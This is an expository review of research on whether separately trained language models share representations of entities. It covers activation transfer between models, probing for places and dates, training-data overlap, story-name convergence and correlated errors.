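Moving activations from one model to another is a stronger test than finding a shared latent, which shows only that both models respond to the same text. It tests whether the second model can use what the first has computed. Kim and colleagues trained two linear maps for each model, one into a common space and one back out. Between these maps are two small networks that all the models share. They connected Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, and later added OLMo-2-7B without changing the rest of the system.

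In one experiment, the state halfway through one model was translated and inserted at the corresponding layer of another, whose upper layers then predicted the next token. Across all pairs of models, this prediction matched the second model's own 72–88% of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points higher than the two models' ordinary agreement with each other. So the second model could use the translated state, and its upper layers largely determined the result. Given the start of a sentence about which AI model it was, a combination of Llama's lower layers and Qwen's upper layers continued with "I am Qwen", so in that example the fact about the entity came from the receiving model.

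Kim and colleagues chose models that were likely to work, by first testing whether a linear map from each candidate to Llama could match texts between the two. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored 5% or less. Translation is therefore easy between only some pairs of language models.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar divide with a harder test. A small network learned to translate middle-layer states from one model to another. On 20 new questions, the translated state was closest to the right question 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance, for three pairs of models: Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, a model with a different design, did no better than chance.

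The next step was to insert the translated state into a receiving model that had seen only the prompt "Answer:" and let it write up to 25 tokens. The test was whether the text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. This worked for only one of the three pairs:

| From → to | With the right question's state | With another question's state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
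| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The transfer succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (ten questions, three times each), which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Even the successful trials usually didn't produce the right answer. For example, a state from a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. The transfer preserved the general type of question but not its subject. If names behaved the same way, a state for Paris might make another model write about a capital city, but not necessarily Paris.

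Moving internal states from one model to another can fail even when the models are closely related. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used a linear map to move states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which share a tokenizer and basic design, and tested the transfer on 396 questions that require more than one step of reasoning. Kim and colleagues cite it as evidence that a receiving model may be unable to use a translated state even when the two models' geometry is similar.

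### Related concepts and synonyms

Cárdenas Piepereit also examined each of the four models separately to see what kind of similarity its states contain, using 12 pairs of related concepts and 12 pairs of synonyms, all with different wording. Related pairs were significantly closer together than chance at every tested layer of Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers of FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, they narrowly missed significance at most layers. Results for synonyms were weaker, and in the middle layers only Mistral placed them significantly closer together than chance.

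With 12 pairs of each type, a non-significant result is weak evidence. But the difference would make sense if the models had mainly learned which things appear together in text, as related concepts often do. Synonyms appear in similar sentences, but a writer who has used one has less reason to use the other.

Paris and the Eiffel Tower are related entities, while Rangoon and Yangon are two names for the same city, much like synonyms. Two models could therefore agree that the tower belongs near Paris without agreeing that Rangoon and Yangon are one city. But the contrast between related concepts and synonyms comes from comparisons within each model, so it doesn't show which kind of information carries over from one model to another.

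### The same arrangement with different neurons

Imagine two models with three neurons each. The numbers here are invented:

| Entity | Neurons in Model A | Neurons in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) |
| Tokyo | (0, 2, 0) | (−4/3, 2/3, −4/3) |
| Barack Obama | (0, 0, 3) | (−2, −2, 1) |

Model A has a perfect entity cell for each entity, and Model B has none. Yet the distances are identical. In both models, Paris is $\sqrt5$ from Tokyo and $\sqrt{10}$ from Obama, and Tokyo is $\sqrt{13}$ from Obama. RSA and CKA are both exactly 1, because Model B's activity is Model A's after a change of axes that preserves every distance:

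$$x_B=x_A-\tfrac{2}{3}\,(s,s,s),\qquad s=\text{the sum of the three numbers in } x_A$$

Silencing the first neuron in Model A would erase Paris's vector and leave Tokyo's and Obama's unchanged. In Model B, it would remove only 11% of the squared length of Paris's vector, but 44% of Tokyo's and Obama's. A search for entity cells would therefore succeed in Model A and fail in Model B, even though both models arrange the entities identically relative to one another.

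Qwen and Llama could differ in this way, storing much of the same information about Obama along different axes. The successful translations between models are consistent with this, since a linear map can undo such a change of axes. But the example is extreme, and distances match far less closely between real models. Real models also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the choice of axes affects what the next layer can easily compute. This may be one reason a translated state can be close to the right one but still fail to produce the right text.

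Nobody seems to have run the corresponding experiment on names, for example by moving the state at "Steve Waugh" from one model to another and checking whether the second model then gives facts about Steve or about Mark.

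## Does agreement come from the entities or from shared text about them?

Suppose Llama and Mistral both place the Eiffel Tower close to Paris and far from Tokyo. Both models may have learned the tower's real location from people who described it, but they were also trained on many of the same web pages and would agree just as well if those pages were wrong. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all learned from overlapping collections of web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles, and that completely independent training data is unattainable at this scale.

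### Four explanations of agreement

The agreement could come from the entity itself. A tower has one location and one height, and careful writers will report the same ones, so two models should agree about it even if they were trained on completely different pages. The agreement could instead come from overlapping training text. It should then shrink as the overlap shrinks, and it should be just as strong for a false story that the shared pages repeat as for a true one.

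Models may also agree because their designs are similar, since nearly all of them are transformers. If so, untrained models of the same design should already agree. Or the models may have learned only the same categories. If two models have both learned what Australian batsmen are usually like, they can treat an unfamiliar batsman's name in the same way without having any information about him. They should then agree about groups but not about individuals within a group, and they should also agree about people who don't exist.

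| Source of agreement | Models with no training text in common | Untrained models | Models that have read the same hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entity itself | agree | don't agree | have no reason to agree |
| Overlapping text | don't agree | don't agree | agree |
| Similar design | agree | agree | agree |
| Knowledge of categories | agree about the type | don't agree | agree about the type |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A text-only model learns about the tower only through text, so the entity and text explanations differ mainly in their predictions for models trained on different pages.

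A transformer's design alone can produce a high similarity score between models, but it probably doesn't explain why they place related entities, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris, near each other. Untrained models can score higher than trained ones on the similarity measure CKA, and Cárdenas Piepereit found the same reversal in middle layers. The suggested reason is that a few very large activations in trained models dominate the measure. But none of 20 tests on untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 found related concepts significantly closer together than chance. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* also reports near-zero similarity between untrained models on its own measure.

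### Places and dates from word associations

In a well-known 2024 paper, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark argued that language models learn about the world and not just about text. They trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations at the names of places and historical figures. The probes predicted a place's coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.88–0.91 and a person's year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.79–0.84. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.) They called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

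Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on 39,585 of their places and 37,539 of their historical figures, but replaced the language model with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42–0.57.

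An average of "Michael" and "Jordan" can't show which Michael Jordan the name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. Training fits this vector to the words around links to the article and to the articles connected with it. The table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector:

| Representation | Coordinates, $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Typical error | Year of death, $R^2$ | Typical error |
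|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates by $R^2$, but they do worse by median error. Pythia's median error for places is half theirs, so it presumably gets most places roughly right and a few very wrong, which $R^2$ penalizes heavily.

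These scores mostly measure knowledge of categories. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would score 0.96–0.97, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death. Within a country, Llama-2's predictions correlated with true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within a century, no representation's correlation exceeded 0.14. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training, every representation predicted that continent's places worse than if it had guessed their average position every time.

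Llama-2 does contain some information about where places are within a country. Barenholtz removed everything in its activity that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest. The probe's predictions correlated with position within a country at 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what static word vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model represents more about where Lyon is within France, for example, than the static vectors supply.

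Given this result, a successful probe on unfamiliar places is no longer good evidence that a model has a map, though the study doesn't show that models lack one. It tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B and didn't examine whether models use the information. The entity vectors also had an advantage because each one represented an already identified entity, and they were learned from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place names.

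The result means that two models could agree about thousands of towns just by tracking which words appear near each name. The towns could still be the source of the agreement, since writers use French words around "Lyon" because Lyon is in France. But some associations reflect the writers. In the GloVe vectors, names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

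### How text statistics can produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such statistics produce regular shapes. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. If $C$ is the table of these frequencies, then

$$C_{ij}=f(i-j),$$

where $f$ repeats every 12 months. Any table with this symmetry is a sum of waves around the year. If $f$ falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave matters most, and it places month $m$ at

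$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\right).$$

The months then form a circle, as they do in language models. Similar reasoning implies that historical years form a smooth line and that a linear function can recover the coordinates of cities.

The circle of months survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months together. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls the statistics of the text. For example, January and February would both still appear near "snow", because the season affects what people write about each of them. So models learn the circle from text, but the text has this pattern because of the year. Two models trained on different text about the months should therefore still form the same circle.

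### Models trained on different languages

The best way to test this is to compare models trained on different text. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of BERT, an older type of language model, trained only on English, only on French and only on Chinese text. Each model processed *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences in total. For each pair of models, the researchers used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best fitted one model's space to the other's, then measured the correlation on the other half.

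The correlation averaged 0.115 across layers. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. These figures are relative to untrained models of the same design, so design alone can't account for them. English and French were more alike than either was to Chinese.

The models agree without a common language, but only weakly. Shared text could still explain some of the agreement, because encyclopedias and newspapers translate and paraphrase material from other languages. The comparison also used whole sentences, so it is limited evidence about individual entities. Much of the story describes things that never existed, such as a prince from an asteroid and a talking fox. The models may agree because princes and foxes are familiar kinds, but not because both have learned about this particular prince from the world.

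Representations of names may depend more on the training text than those of other words. *Lost in Evaluation* (2019) examined systems that translate words by matching static vectors across languages. When the vectors came from different training text, accuracy fell somewhat for ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives, but by over 50% for proper nouns. Accuracy on names also varied greatly between languages. The English–German and English–Danish tests had 279 names in common, and the system translated 89% of them correctly into German but only 51% into Danish. These methods are old, but the result agrees with the earlier comparison of parts of a novel, where names also matched less well than common nouns.

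### Synthetic languages with no words in common

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) excluded shared text by inventing the languages. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two others, which produces 16 visible words. Two languages use the same rules in the early rounds but different rules and symbols in the later ones, so a sentence and its translation share the early hidden symbols but no words.

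The researchers trained one transformer on each language. In the middle layers, if two sentences were close together in one model, their translations tended to be close together in the other. This similarity was strongest when the languages shared three of the four levels of rules and weakest when they shared only one. It was also weak with too little training text.

The explanation starts from an ideal next-word predictor, which works upwards from the visible words to the hidden symbols behind them, then back down to the next word. Predictors for both languages have to infer the same upper symbols, but their first and last steps deal with words that belong to only one language, so they should be most alike halfway through. This matches the rise and fall across BERT's layers. It may also partly explain the low scores in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, which came from the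 last layers of single-language models.

Shared rules gave the models a similar arrangement but not the same directions. Doshi and colleagues tested this within a single model trained on both languages. A linear probe trained to read a hidden symbol from sentences in one language failed on the other unless some training sentences mixed the two. The amount of training text needed for the probe to transfer was proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the rate of mixing. Separately trained models are even less likely to use the same directions.

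The theory shows that models can agree without sharing any training text, as long as their texts have a common source. In the experiment, that source is a set of rules chosen by the researchers, but in real text it could be the entities or the habits of the people who write about them. Each level of the hierarchy also has only 16 symbols, so all of them are very common, unlike most named people. When Doshi and colleagues reduced one language's share of the training text, similarity fell, and it would probably also fall for rarely mentioned entities.

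### Entities that exist only in text

Sherlock Holmes is fictional, so no one could have observed where he lived. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that words such as "Sherlock Holmes", "unicorn" and "dragon" refer to nothing but still have a place in the structure that models share. For example, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same is true of their Portuguese equivalents.

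This shows that models can agree about something that doesn't physically exist. It is weaker evidence against the entity explanation in general, because Conan Doyle's stories are real and thousands of readers have described them. Anyone who describes the stories accurately will put Holmes in Baker Street. In terms of the birthplace example, this is copying from a single source, which is authoritative because no fact outside the stories could make it wrong.

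Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies about it to a preprint server, and several popular chatbots then presented the condition as real, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Because the disease doesn't exist, the chatbots' agreement can only have come from text, and very little text was enough to start it. But a chatbot with web search can find such studies while answering, so the episode doesn't show that the models learned about the disease in training.

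### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Models can also agree on whom to write about when the prompt names no one. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse" and 26.5% contained the name "Elias". The share that contained at least one of 11 words, among them the names Mara and Elara, was 88.3%.

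The world can't explain this, and neither can the frequency of the name in ordinary text:

| Text | Uses of "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 |
| Web fiction in OLMo 3's main training data | 4.0 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 |
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

The most likely source is the later training data, which developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the stage where the model imitates example answers, 8% where it learns which of two answers people prefer, and 10.9% in the final reinforcement stage. Hamilton and Mimno think that other companies probably used the same preference data. They also suspect that this training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave harmless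 characters such as lighthouse keepers. A small shared dataset can therefore create strong agreement that would be hard to predict from the main training text.

The agreement is still partial. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that each model and each language has its own favourite names. Banning the favourites made models settle on other names. This suggests that the models share a narrow way of choosing names more than a preference for Elias. He is closer to a stock character than to an individual, which fits the category explanation.

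### Questions about things nobody has described

If a concept is completely new, neither the world nor any training text can supply the answer to a question about it. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how much models still agree in this case. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, such as physics and law, and choose a "correct" answer to each. Other models then chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. This rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

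Style is part of the explanation. When a paragraph came first, the correct answer was often the longest. But always choosing the longest answer wouldn't produce 86%, and human guessers did much worse than the models. Choosing the answer to which an open model assigned the highest probability as free text gave only 32–34% on the direct questions and 49–56% on the others.

Models from before ChatGPT couldn't do this, even one with 20 billion parameters, while the base version of the much smaller Mistral 7B could. So neither transformer design nor size is enough. Newer models may have learned the same patterns as earlier chatbots by training on web pages those chatbots wrote.

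These results set a baseline for agreement about entities. If two models give the same answer about an obscure footballer, both may have learned the fact in training, or both may be making the same sort of guess. Researchers could measure how much agreement comes from guessing by mixing invented footballers in with the real ones.

### The same wrong answers

Shared errors are useful evidence because the facts can't directly explain them. In the birthplace example, two models misled by independent sources would name the same wrong city only one time in 15, while two models misled by copies of one mistaken biography would always do so.

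Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on general exam questions, using two public collections of model answers:

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

In the larger collection, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when the same company had made both models and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection. Models from different companies may be less independent than they appear.

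*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and if the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

Shared text is only one possible cause of shared errors. Exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and models with the same partial knowledge may choose the same one. When the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer are also counted as sharing an error. This could partly explain why better models seem to agree more on their mistakes, since a larger share of their remaining "errors" would come from the answer key. The questions also cover many subjects, so these figures don't show how often models share a false belief about a particular person.

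### The world as people describe it

Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained systems share structure, but deny that this structure reveals reality at its most fundamental level, a claim they attribute to Huh and colleagues. One of their arguments uses an old experiment in which someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Models may therefore agree about "hot" because the people who wrote their training text have similar bodies. Ramidi and Scharp add that plenty of writing doesn't record observations, and that all available data comes from people living under the conditions found on Earth.

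Adding photographs to the training data wouldn't remove this dependence, because people choose what to photograph and design cameras to suit human vision. A model trained only on protein structures might learn concepts that have no counterpart in a language model.

The criticism applies especially to named entities, because people name the things they care about. A rock on the bed of the Seine has as definite a location as the Eiffel Tower, but two language models will agree only about the tower. People also decide what counts as part of an entity, including the tower's lifts but not the visitors inside them.

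Defenders of convergence can reply that text contains many partly independent observations of the world. Surveyors, taxi drivers and tourists all have their own reasons to get the tower's location right, and most have never read what the others wrote. Huh and colleagues' proof of convergence in an idealised world is a formal version of this argument. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* adds that image models and language models directly share very little training data, even if both kinds of data come from the web.

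The two sides are partly answering different questions. Human interests explain why models represent the tower and not the rock. They don't explain why models agree that the tower is in Paris, because its location doesn't depend on what people choose to write about. Agreement that the tower is romantic does depend on how people feel about it, so a model trained on the writing of people who found it ugly could disagree without being wrong about the tower.
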